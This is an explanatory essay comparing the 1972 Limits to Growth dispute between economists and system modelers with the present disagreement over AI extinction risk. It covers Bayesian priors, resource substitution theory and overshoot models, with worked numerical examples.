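# Economists and System Modelers on Catastrophe: The 1970s Growth Debate and Today's Dispute over AI Extinction Risk

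## The two disputes and the claim that priors drove them

In March 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a short book called *The Limits to Growth*. Using a computer model of the world, the team forecast that growth in population and industry would end in collapse within about a hundred years unless people chose to stop it sooner. Most economists who responded did not believe the forecast. They expected scarcity to raise the price of resources, which would lead people to use less and look for alternatives. Many ecologists and environmentalists thought the book was broadly right.

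There is now a similar dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Many specialists in AI and in existential risk (the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) think there is a real chance that AI will kill most or all people. Skilled generalist forecasters and many economists think the chance is far smaller.

One possible explanation for both disputes is that each camp saw what its training had prepared it to see, and the evidence did little to change either camp's views. This explanation is hard to assess because "prior" can mean several things and because fields differ in more than their training. People working on AI have already looked to the earlier dispute for guidance. *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*, which came out of a project called "Can we know what to do about AI?", examines how the 1972 book's claims held up.

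### The growth debate

The book began with Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who believed that the world's problems were tangled together and that nobody was managing them. In 1968 he and some like-minded people formed the Club of Rome, which by 1970 had 75 members of 25 nationalities. They wanted a study of what they called the Predicament of Mankind but had no method for it. According to Hecox's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), they found one on June 29, 1970, when Jay Forrester of MIT spoke to the Club in Bern.

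Forrester was an electrical engineer who had worked on automatic control before moving to MIT's management school in 1956. There he applied the idea of feedback to companies. He argued that waves of hiring and layoffs came from managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He named his approach system dynamics. It uses a computer to track stocks, the flows that fill and drain them, and the delays before anyone responds. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) reports that Forrester sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home from Bern. Club members spent ten days in July examining it, and the Club then set up a one-year, $250,000 study at MIT with money from the Volkswagen Foundation.

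Forrester continued alone and published a version called World2 in *World Dynamics* (1971), which drew criticism in scientific journals but almost no public attention. Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, led the Club's team of seventeen, which divided World2 into more detailed sectors and called the result World3. Donella Meadows drafted the popular account, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). *The Limits to Growth* projected "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity" if existing trends continued. The team's remedy was to hold population and capital constant, a condition they called global equilibrium.

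This time the public noticed. The publisher, Potomac Associates, hired a public relations firm, and on March 2, 1972, Meadows presented the findings to about 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The Xerox Corporation paid for the event. The full equations and data came out two and a half years later, though a few groups of critics saw drafts before then.

The dispute began before most participants could have checked the book's claims. Politicians at the Smithsonian voiced guarded concern and asked for more study. Businessmen doubted that growth had to end. Environmentalists seized on the book as hard evidence for what they already believed, and economists dismissed it as another version of Thomas Malthus, who had warned in 1798 that population would outrun food. Hecox, an economist himself, wrote that these reactions "rested primarily upon intuition and professional prejudice"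 and that very few of the early ones followed a careful reading. This is an early form of the claim that priors drove the dispute, but it is one observer's impression of the first days' reactions, drawn largely from press reports, and doesn't establish what people thought once they had read the book.

Paul Ehrlich was the best known of the ecologists on the modelers' side. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass famine and, along with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, had prepared an audience for bad news about the planet. Events helped too. Nordhaus, Stavins and Weitzman (1992) point to rapid population growth and pollution in developing countries and, after 1973, to soaring oil prices and slowing economic growth in rich ones. *The Limits to Growth* eventually sold around ten million copies.

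Robert Solow, the MIT economist whose work underlies the modern theory of economic growth, was among the sharpest critics. In "Is the End of the World at Hand?", excerpted in Spodek's *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, he called the models' doomsday ending "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion". If a model assumes finite stocks and an economy that keeps drawing on them, collapse follows in a step or two of reasoning. William Nordhaus of Yale criticized *World Dynamics* in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". A group at the University of Sussex published a rebuttal, *Models of Doom*, that was longer than the book it attacked. According to Project Syndicate (2022), the economists' shared complaint was that the modelers had left out how scarcity raises prices and how higher prices lead to substitution, thrift and invention.

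### The dispute over AI

Extinction risk from AI means the probability that AI will cause the human species to die out by some date. Studies rarely cover exactly the same event, and the differences are large. In the 2022 tournament described below, AI extinction meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000. AI catastrophe requires far fewer deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it as AI killing more than one person in ten worldwide within five years. A 2023 study used existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Someone could consistently put AI catastrophe at 5% and AI extinction at 0.1%, so two people's numbers may differ partly because they answered different questions.

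The Forecasting Research Institute, whose authors include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run most of the studies comparing the camps. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters and experts on the various dangers, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly in geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a United States intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts lack one even on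 the milder question of when AI will match people across most tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Track records therefore cannot directly settle whom to believe.

AI researchers disagree with each other about extinction risk as much as they disagree with outsiders. Hundreds of prominent figures signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement among its evidence for a broad consensus in the field. Individual estimates suggest less agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the probability of doom as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01%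 for LeCun, but warns that people mean different things by doom. Some newer estimates from inside the industry are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives an estimate of about 50% with no date attached.

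Economists play a smaller part in the AI dispute than they did in the 1972 one. Most of them write about AI's effects on growth, wages and jobs, and have published no estimate of extinction risk. Their growth forecasts are often modest, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the contrast with AI researchers to the researchers' expectation of AGI, which economists, with a few notable exceptions, do not share. If so, economists are calm about AI because of a forecast about technology, whereas in the 1970s they were calm because of a theory of how economies respond to scarcity. This difference weakens the resemblance between the two disputes.

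### Bayes' rule and a gap that survives good reasoning

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before looking at a particular piece of evidence. People often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but no calculation can show which past events are the right comparison. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, so someone who uses them as the comparison will start with a low probability of extinction from AI, while someone who looks at how species have fared after meeting a more capable competitor will start higher.

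A likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. What moves a reasonable person is the likelihood ratio, which compares that figure with the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' rule ties the pieces together, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The rule then reads:

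**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a skeptic starts with a 0.12% probability that a danger is real and a worried person starts with 20%. These were the median estimates of the skeptical and concerned groups at the end of a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Both agree that a piece of new evidence is ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The skeptic's odds rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, a probability of 1.2%. The worried person's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%.

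Neither person has made a mistake. They gave the same evidence the same weight and did the same calculation, yet their estimates went from 20 percentage points apart to 70. The worried person's odds are still 208 times the skeptic's, as they were at the start, because both were multiplied by ten. Someone who saw only the two final estimates might well conclude that one person was ignoring the facts.

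More evidence of the same strength does bring them together, provided each piece is new and does not repeat what the last one already showed:

| Pieces of tenfold evidence | Started at 0.12% | Started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% |
| One | 1.2% | 71% |
| Two | 11% | 96% |
| Three | 55% | 99.6% |

We should therefore expect people who began far apart to still disagree after one round of argument, even if they reason correctly. Their disagreement would be harder to excuse if it persisted after a long run of strong, shared evidence.

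According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a theorem by Robert Aumann shows that rational people with identical priors must reach the same conclusion if they know each other's conclusions and know each other to be rational. If different professions give their members different priors, the theorem does not rule out such standoffs between them.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, objects to using single probabilities for AI risk at all. It asks the reader to imagine a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. People asked how sure they are of rolling a star could fairly answer one in six, since they know of only one. Asked whether a star could come up, they could answer four in six. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this sort, and that a single figure hides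 it. A person who starts at 0.12% and a person who starts at 20% may partly be making different assumptions about what they don't know. That doesn't invalidate the worked example, but it is a reason not to treat either starting figure as a measurement.

### What a field can hand its members

"Disciplinary prior" here means what people bring to a question from their field's training, before they examine the evidence. It comes in three forms, and each enters Bayes' rule at a different place.

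The plainest kind of prior is a **starting probability**. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and others to forecast American growth. Most economists stayed near recent trends, even though they expected AI to advance a good deal. Their reasons included historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies, which are not obviously a bad basis for a starting probability.

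A field also gives its members a **model structure**, the parts and connections they assume a system has, which affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose the price of copper doubles. An economist whose model has buyers and sellers responding to prices sees the increase as the start of a correction. A system modeler whose model has long delays may see it as a warning that came too late. They therefore multiply their prior odds by different likelihood ratios. If one ratio is above one and the other is below, the same evidence moves them further apart. More data of that kind will not help until they agree on how the system works.

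A field's **standard of proof** also determines what counts as evidence. *The Case for Methodological Pluralism* (Norgaard, 1989) describes economics as having one dominant pattern of thinking, the market model, and one accepted standard, the statistical testing that goes with it, while ecologists used many approaches and gave field observation more respect. When an argument fails their field's standard, people set it aside without assigning it a likelihood ratio, so their odds don't change.

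Donella Meadows came close to this account at the time. In *The Unavoidable A Priori*, Meadows (1976) compared system dynamics with econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, and found that the two schools chose different problems, built models with different structures and judged them by different tests. She called each school's approach a "paradigm", borrowing Thomas Kuhn's term, and thought communication between the schools was almost impossible. She acknowledged that she was a party to the dispute and wrote that her biases would be apparent to everyone but her.

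### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Meadows allowed that part of the hostility might have more mundane causes, such as the personalities of the founders, academic parochialism and competition for grants. These causes would produce different evidence than disciplinary priors would, so the two should not be conflated, as they often are.

If temperament, a person's general readiness to expect trouble, drives the dispute, the worriers in every field should give high risk estimates, and should do so for other dangers too. Lincoln Gordon, of the research institute Resources for the Future, suspected something similar. In a talk, Gordon (1976) remarked on a "widespread will to believe in limits to growth" that persisted despite every rebuttal. He guessed that it drew on unease about technologies and institutions growing beyond anyone's control, though he called this a layman's speculation.

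Political values are views about what matters and who should decide. If they drove the disputes, economists should split among themselves along political lines. Milton Friedman, a free-market economist, and Paul Samuelson, a Keynesian, argued over economics for years, yet Norgaard thought their views on environment and development were closer to each other than to those of the ecologists Paul Ehrlich and Daniel Janzen. If he was right, a person's field mattered more than their politics in the growth debate, though he was relying on general knowledge and had not surveyed anyone. A factual argument can also rest on unstated values, so *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on a popular podcast, separates the speakers' moral premises from their definitional, factual and causal ones.

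If career interest drove the estimates, they would favor the forecaster's employer and change when the forecaster changed jobs. Some safety staff at AI companies give high odds of extinction, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation because their employers sell AI. A cynic can answer that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. But if career interest explains high and low estimates equally well, neither is evidence for it.

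Selection is the hardest to separate from training. People may choose a field, or volunteer for a survey, because of what they already believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect could be. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers answering a closely related question in 2023 had given a median of 5%. The wording differed a little and more than two years had passed, but self-selection probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Studies of experts have the same weakness. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A gap caused by selection should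 already exist among first-year students, whereas one caused by training should open between the first year and the last.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Disciplinary priors | Opinion splits by field, persists through shared evidence and survives failed forecasts |
| Evidence | Opinion converges as results come in, whatever people's fields |
| Temperament | The same people worry in every field, and about other dangers as well |
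| Political values | Opinion splits by politics inside each field |
| Career interest | Estimates change with employer or funding |
| Selection | The gap exists before training begins, and depends on who agrees to answer |

None of these predictions works as a test by itself. A split by field would also appear if the fields held different evidence, so persistent disagreement is informative only after the evidence has been shared. Even then it is ambiguous, both for the reason in the worked example and because scientists in general rarely abandon a position. Forecasters who barely change their views after two months of arguing about AI are behaving much as other researchers do. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents and reports that, when asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% described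 some updating, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

Opinion may not split by field, either. *Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared how fast computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists expect AI to advance and spread. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between those groups showed a statistically significant difference, close to what chance alone would produce, although individuals disagreed widely. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who assumes that economists and computer scientists expect different futures. The questions did not cover extinction, however, so the fields may still disagree about that risk.

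## Substitution: why economists expected scarcity to correct itself

Solow (1973), in *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, traced the forecast of collapse to three assumptions: that natural resources and the environment's capacity to absorb waste are finite, that the economy uses them up at an increasing rate, and that nothing slows their use as they run low. He rejected the third because prices in a market economy discourage the use of scarce things.

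Most economists agreed and expected much of the correction to come from substitution, which means replacing a scarce input with another input or a new technique.

### What a rising price does

If the world's richest copper deposits run low, miners move to leaner ore, which costs more to dig and refine, and the price of copper goes up. Builders and manufacturers waste less of it, and scrap dealers find that old wiring is worth stripping. Mining companies can afford to search in remote places and work deposits they had written off, while cable makers try aluminum. If the price stays high long enough, anyone who invents a way to do without copper can make a fortune. All of these people can act on the price alone, without knowing how much copper is left in the earth or caring about future generations.

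The size of a resource depends partly on economics. The British economist Wilfred Beckerman argued in 1974 that many materials that are useless at current costs and with current techniques may become valuable later (reprinted in DBx 2024, *quotation of the day*). A count of the tons now worth mining therefore understates what people could eventually use.

In a chapter of Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), Joseph Stiglitz, a younger growth theorist, listed the conditions that must all hold before a resource can threaten growth. The resource must be in short supply relative to its use, impossible to renew or recycle, and necessary for production. It must have no existing substitute, and people must be unable to develop one. Users must also be near the limit of how efficiently they can use it. Economists who apply these conditions will find most warnings about running out of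 a resource incomplete.

### Hotelling's rule

A price that rose only when the last ore was gone would come too late. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling gave a reason to expect it sooner. The owner of an oil well can pump a barrel today and bank the profit, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it next year. If owners expect the profit on a barrel to grow more slowly than money in the bank, they pump now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for later. If they expect it to grow faster, they wait, which raises today's price. The two choices are equally attractive only when:

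**(next year's price − extraction cost) = (this year's price − extraction cost) × (1 + interest rate)**

The profit per barrel rises at the rate of interest. If oil sells for $10, costs $4 to extract and the interest rate is 5%, the $6 profit must rise to $6.30 next year. With extraction costs unchanged, the price rises to $10.30. After 14 years the profit has roughly doubled and the price is about $16.

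The rule also implies that news of future scarcity raises prices before the scarcity arrives. If geologists announce that there is only half as much oil as everyone thought, owners expect high prices later and hold oil back, so the price jumps now, perhaps decades before any well runs dry. Solow found that the models lacked this kind of mechanism.

But this depends on how far ahead owners can see. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist at Vanderbilt University who had made his name in mainstream theory before turning against it, thought they could see about thirty years ahead at best. He compared the oil market to an auction of the *Mona Lisa* at which only he and a neighbor who hated Renaissance painting could bid. The painting would sell for a few dollars because other people who wanted it couldn't bid, just as future generations can't bid for today's oil. Stiglitz answered that today's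 owner can sell to someone who will later sell to someone else, so each buyer has a reason to care what the next will pay. Georgescu-Roegen replied that nobody in the early American oil fields had behaved as though they were saving fuel for a distant shortage.

Hotelling's rule is a deduction about how well-informed owners would behave, and it hasn't described prices especially well. *Nonrenewable Resource Scarcity* (Krautkraemer, 1998) reviewed the empirical work and found that observed data often contradict the rule. Exploration, differences in ore quality and better technology also affect prices, and they can hide the steady rise the rule predicts for a long time.

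### Barnett and Morse's falling costs

Economists also had historical evidence. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse of Resources for the Future tested whether resources in the United States had become scarcer. They reasoned that if people had to turn to worse land and leaner ore, each unit of output would take more labor and capital to produce. Between 1870 and 1957, the labor and capital needed per unit fell for farm products and minerals, even though the country used enormous quantities of minerals over that period. Timber was the main exception.

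Barnett and Morse attributed falling costs to new techniques, new deposits, imports and substitution. *Increasing resource scarcity* later extended the cost series past 1957 and, despite its title, found that scarcity by this measure was mostly still decreasing. Many economists therefore read *The Limits to Growth* in light of nearly a century of data that seemed to contradict it.

It is harder to say how well the data predict future scarcity. As machinery improves, a mine's costs can keep falling until the ore is almost gone. Prices should be a better guide because they include owners' expectations, but if owners are wrong about how much is left, their prices will be wrong too. *Measuring natural resource scarcity*, which reexamined Barnett and Morse's method and followed relative prices up to 1973, concluded that the evidence alone could not settle whether scarcity was increasing. Norgaard,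 in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, adds that Barnett and Morse had noticed most of the conceptual difficulties but avoided them.

Georgescu-Roegen explained the problem with an analogy to aging. Doctors know that arteries tend to harden with age because they have watched millions of people grow old, but someone who had watched a single person up to the age of thirty might conclude that it never happens. Humanity has one planet and one industrial history, and Georgescu-Roegen thought the years that Barnett and Morse studied were a mineral bonanza that would have supported any theory of continuous growth. Their work is good evidence that scarcity had not yet hurt the American economy, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a resource is nearly gone.

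### What losing a resource costs

Economists modeled this with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far users shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If the price of a resource rises 1% relative to the price of capital, and firms respond by using 1% less of the resource per unit of capital, the elasticity is 1. Capital here means machines, buildings and other equipment that people have made.

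The simplest version keeps the elasticity constant. With a weight of 0.9 on capital (K) and 0.1 on the resource (R), output (Y) is:

**Y = [0.9 × K^ρ + 0.1 × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity**

When the elasticity is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as the elasticity approaches 1, the formula approaches Y = K^0.9 × R^0.1. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool of growth theory.

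Start with K, R and Y all equal to 1. Now hold capital fixed and cut resource use by 90%, so that R is 0.1. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the bracket comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.316, or 0.932. Squaring that gives output of 0.87, a loss of 13%. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, the bracket comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, and output is 1 divided by 1.9, or 0.53. The same shortage has cost almost half of output. The differences grow as the resource dwindles further:

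| Resource use | Output at elasticity 2 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 79% | 53% |
| 1% | 83% | 63% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 50% | 1% |
| None | 81% | 0% | 0% |

At any elasticity above 1, the economy can produce without the resource, keeping 81% of its output at an elasticity of 2 and about 73% at 1.5. At 1 or below, output goes to zero with the resource. But the last two columns of the table show output falling in very different ways, and the difference is clearer when capital is added. After the 90% cut, an economy with an elasticity of 1 can regain all its output by building 29% more capital, while no finite amount is enough at an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, output can never exceed ten times the resource used, however much capital is added.

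### Making a finite stock last forever

In 1974 the *Review of Economic Studies* published a set of papers on whether an economy could continue forever on a finite stock of natural resources. *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix 2019) reports that Solow took up the subject after being, in his words, "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*.

In his paper, Solow assumed a constant population, no technical progress and a resource essential to production, and asked whether every generation could consume the same amount. This is clearly possible if the elasticity is above 1 and clearly impossible if it is below 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, Solow proved that some positive level of consumption can last forever if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's. In a competitive economy, each exponent equals the share of national income that goes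 to the owners of that input, so capital's share must exceed the resource's.

A simplified example shows where the condition comes from. Suppose people add the same amount of capital every year, so that the stock grows from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. They can then keep output level while using less of the resource each year. If capital's share is twice the resource's, use can fall in inverse proportion to the square of the capital stock, from 1 to 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16. Those numbers never add up to more than 1.65, so a finite stock is enough. If the shares are equal, use falls only from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. That sum grows without limit, so it would eventually exhaust any finite stock.

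Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, added population growth and technical progress. Consumption per head can then hold steady if population grows more slowly than the rate of technical progress divided by the resource's share. A small share makes this condition easy to meet. If the share is 0.1, progress of a little over 0.2% a year is enough to offset population growth of 2%. Stiglitz listed returns to scale, the gains that come from producing more, as a third force supporting growth.

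Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal asked what a planner should choose when adding up the well-being of all generations but discounting the later ones. In a Cobb-Douglas economy without technical progress, the best plan by this standard lets consumption dwindle toward zero, even when Solow's condition holds and consumption could have lasted. Stiglitz similarly found that, under discounting, consumption per head keeps growing only if technical progress stretches the resource faster than the planner discounts the future.

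Georgescu-Roegen thought it was a mistake to discount the future when deciding how fast to use resources. If three people have six rations and know that one of them will die each day, it is sensible for them to eat three rations on the first day, two on the second and one on the third. A nation doesn't expect to die out on such a schedule, so it has no comparable reason to use its resources early.

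### Pollution as a missing price

The price mechanism works only on things that have prices. Solow knew this, and in the long extracts from his 1973 essay that Spodek posted, he explicitly denies that he is arguing for leaving everything to the market. Factories, power plants and drivers dump too much waste into air and water because they don't pay the full cost, and Solow thought anyone in their place would do the same. He called this a flaw in the price system and said governments could repair it.

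Solow's preferred remedy was a charge on each unit of waste. It would raise the price of polluting goods, so people would buy fewer of them. It would also raise money for further cleanup and give producers a reason to find cleaner methods. Solow cited an estimate that the United States had spent about $8.5 billion on pollution control in 1970, or 1% of its national product. He thought an active policy might cost $50 billion a year by 2000, about 2% of the national product by then, which he compared to losing half of one year's growth. Stopping growth would achieve less, because it would hold emissions roughly where they were, when people wanted to cut some of them by half or more.

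When copper runs short, its price rises without government action, but a charge on sulfur exists only if a legislature passes it. Twenty years later, Nordhaus (1992) acknowledged in *Lethal Model 2* that economists could not promise that markets would take care of the environment, and that legislators had "proved immune" to the idea of pollution taxes. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, likewise warns that because people do not generally trade environmental resources, signals of their scarcity may be inadequate. A critic of growth could therefore accept Solow's whole analysis of pollution and still expect a bad outcome.

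### The objection from physics

Georgescu-Roegen and his former student Herman Daly objected more fundamentally that the 1974 results were impossible. "On paper, one can write a production function any way one likes," Georgescu-Roegen wrote in Smith's volume, and he called Solow's use of one a conjuring trick. They argued that capital and labor are agents that turn resources into goods. Better tools can reduce waste, but a sawmill cannot make up for a lack of logs. In economists' terms, these agents and resources are mostly complements, which are needed together, and only to a small extent substitutes. Daly revived the dispute in 1997, likening Solow's economy to a recipe that makes a cake with only a cook and a kitchen.

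Georgescu-Roegen also argued that accumulating capital would deplete the resource stock faster, because machines are themselves made of resources. Couix shows that this fails as a criticism of the mathematics. In Solow's model, new capital comes out of total output, which already took resources to make, and the stock still lasts.

The objection therefore has to rest on a stronger claim, that there is a ceiling on how much anyone can get from a unit of resource. Georgescu-Roegen took this claim from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Sadi Carnot had proved in 1824 that no engine, however well designed, can turn all the heat it receives into work, and Georgescu-Roegen thought that every good must similarly require some minimum of energy and material. The formula also gives a ceiling on output per unit of resource when the elasticity is below 1, as with the factor of ten in the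 worked example. So the two sides were closer to asking the same question than Georgescu-Roegen allowed when he insisted that the issue had nothing to do with elasticities.

The economists replied that output measures value, which can rise without any increase in weight. People can shift their spending toward goods that need less material, or choose better products instead of bigger ones. Couix grants that a physical minimum is a firm limit only if the quality of goods stays the same. Stiglitz also said he was not concerned with the very long run, in which exponential growth obviously has to stop. He reported an informed consensus that nearly boundless energy, perhaps from the sun, would be available at reasonable cost within a century. Georgescu-Roegen answered that if economists were making claims only about the near future, they had no business assuring people that markets would prevent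 ecological catastrophe. He also expected shortages of matter to eventually prove more serious than shortages of energy.

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, which seems right. Carnot's limit applies to engines, and nobody has used it to derive a limit on the value of what people can enjoy. The economists had not shown that value could keep rising while the material used to produce it shrank toward zero.

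### What economists had measured by 1974

Solid measurements supported some of the economists' premises. Barnett and Morse had documented the fall in extraction costs. National accounts showed that resource owners received a small share of income, and Nordhaus's later figures of about 0.1 for resources and 0.2 for capital would comfortably meet Solow's condition.

But those shares are a reliable guide to the future only if the elasticity stays at 1. If it is lower, the resource's share grows as the resource runs down. In the worked example, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the share from 10% to 53% after the 90% cut. Meeting Solow's condition at the start would therefore not guarantee that it was still met after the cut.

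Stiglitz turned this into a rough test. If substitution were hard, the shares of income going to scarce resources should have risen. Over the previous hundred years they mostly had not. Land's share had fallen from as much as half of income in earlier times, even though there were many more people per acre. He acknowledged that inventions that made land more productive could explain this just as well as easy substitution.

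Economists also had direct estimates. Nordhaus and James Tobin had published some in 1972 that put the elasticity above 1, and Solow and Stiglitz both relied on them. But the estimates came from an economy with plenty of resources, and the theory depends on what happens when hardly any are left. Firms may find it easy to cut their fuel use by half and very hard to eliminate the last tenth. Stiglitz said he knew of no convincing test of whether the elasticity would stay constant, and he suspected the margins of error were wide enough for optimists and pessimists to go on arguing.

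The most important premise was therefore a default, and Solow was open about why he chose it. If production doesn't need the resource, there is no problem to study, and if output per unit of resource has a ceiling, no positive level of consumption can last forever. He called the case in between the interesting one. The Cobb-Douglas function fitted that case, kept the algebra manageable and was already familiar from growth theory. Couix notes that the model has only one resource, one kind of capital and one product, so it leaves out the examples of substitution that economists gave, such as making liquid fuel from coal or buying goods that need less energy.

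Technical progress was also a default assumption in the models, where it arrived at a steady rate from outside the economy. Groth (2007) points out that with future technology taken as given, the models could not settle whether growth would last.

Solow's criticism of the modelers thus applies in part to his own work. He said that they came close to assuming the collapse they predicted. In the 1974 models, lasting consumption follows almost as directly from the assumption that output per unit of resource has no upper limit. But the economists' model was simple enough to show exactly which number the answer depended on.

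They had no measurement of that number for the cases that mattered, so the dispute was over who had to prove what. Stiglitz wanted the pessimists to show that substitution was hard in each industry, that consumers would not change their habits and that the outlook for invention was poor. Georgescu-Roegen thought this was backward, because the optimists had never shown that substitution was easy. Much of their disagreement came from the standards of proof each man had learned in his training. Stiglitz himself wrote that economists' usual tools were "not likely to resolve this issue for those who are firmly committed" to a side.

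A high elasticity means that people can largely replace one input with another, but it doesn't measure how long they take. In the 1974 models this substitution happens smoothly and promptly. Real mines, power plants and cities take years or decades to replace, and Solow conceded in the 1973 essay that private responses to scarcity might be "too slow". Delays of this kind are central to the World3 model.

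## Overshoot: why system modelers expected collapse

In system dynamics, a stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of people alive or factories standing. A stock changes only through its flows, such as births and deaths, so in any system dynamics model it takes time to respond, even if people change their behavior overnight.

A stock can also affect its own flows, which Forrester called feedback. In a reinforcing loop, growth leads to more growth. Children grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machines for new factories. A balancing loop works like a thermostat, pushing a stock back toward some level. When a population outgrows its food supply, for example, people have less to eat and more of them die.

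Meadows and colleagues thought that reinforcing loops had dominated since the industrial revolution. Medicine and better food had cut death rates while birth rates had fallen only a little, and world industrial output grew by 7% a year from 1963 to 1968. They assumed that balancing loops would eventually stop this growth, and wanted to know whether it would level off smoothly or overshoot and collapse.

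### Carrying capacity

Ecologists had studied the same problem in animals. They call the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely its carrying capacity, and the simplest description of how a population approaches it is the logistic equation:

**growth in a year = r × N × (1 − N/K)**

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. In *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, Richerson and Boyd recommend this equation and its extensions to people who argue about human population without stating a model.

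For example, a herd of 200 deer might live on a range that can feed 1,000. With unlimited food the herd would grow by half each year, so r is 0.5. In the first year it grows by 0.5 × 200 × 0.8, or 80 deer. Growth slows as the range fills, and the herd levels off without passing 1,000.

Now suppose that births and deaths depend on how crowded the range was two years earlier. The herd reaches 973 in its fifth year, but its growth rate still depends on the earlier count of 549, so it grows by another 23%. It peaks at 1,362 in the eighth year, falls to 731 by the thirteenth and then starts to climb again. This is overshoot, but the range is unharmed and the herd recovers.

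Hungry deer also damage the range. If every five deer above the carrying capacity strip enough vegetation in a year to reduce that capacity by one deer, the herd still peaks at 1,362, but this time it falls to 389, and the range can then feed only 629.

Overshoot thus requires continued growth, a limit, and a delayed response. If exceeding the limit also lowers it, the population can collapse. The speed of growth also matters. If the herd could grow by only 10% a year, the same two-year delay would cause no overshoot. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving. Every driver reacts with some delay, which does no harm at low speed, but a blindfolded driver taking directions from a passenger reacts later and so needs to drive more slowly.

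Deer and goats overgraze their land when they have no predators, and people have depleted fisheries in the same way. Meadows, Randers and Meadows later listed the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery, after centuries of sustainable fishing, among their signs of overshoot. But people, unlike deer, can raise the carrying capacity of their land and have done so many times, so the analogy doesn't settle the point that economists cared about most.

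### Why a larger reserve buys little time

The modelers replied that raising a limit helps less than most people expect. Newspapers and governments usually estimated how long a mineral would last by dividing known reserves by current use. If reserves are 400 times this year's use, they will last 400 years, provided that use never grows.

Suppose instead that use grows at a steady rate r. After T years, people will have used (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the amount they use this year. The reserve runs out when that total reaches s, the years of supply at current use. Solving for T gives what the book calls the exponential reserve index:

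**T = ln(rs + 1) / r**

With s = 400 and r = 3%, rs + 1 is 13. Its natural logarithm is 2.565, and dividing by 0.03 gives a T of about 86 years. If geologists find enough ore to make the reserve five times as large, s becomes 2,000 and T becomes 137 years, an increase of only 51 years. Doubling a reserve can never add more than the time use takes to double, which is 23 years at this growth rate.

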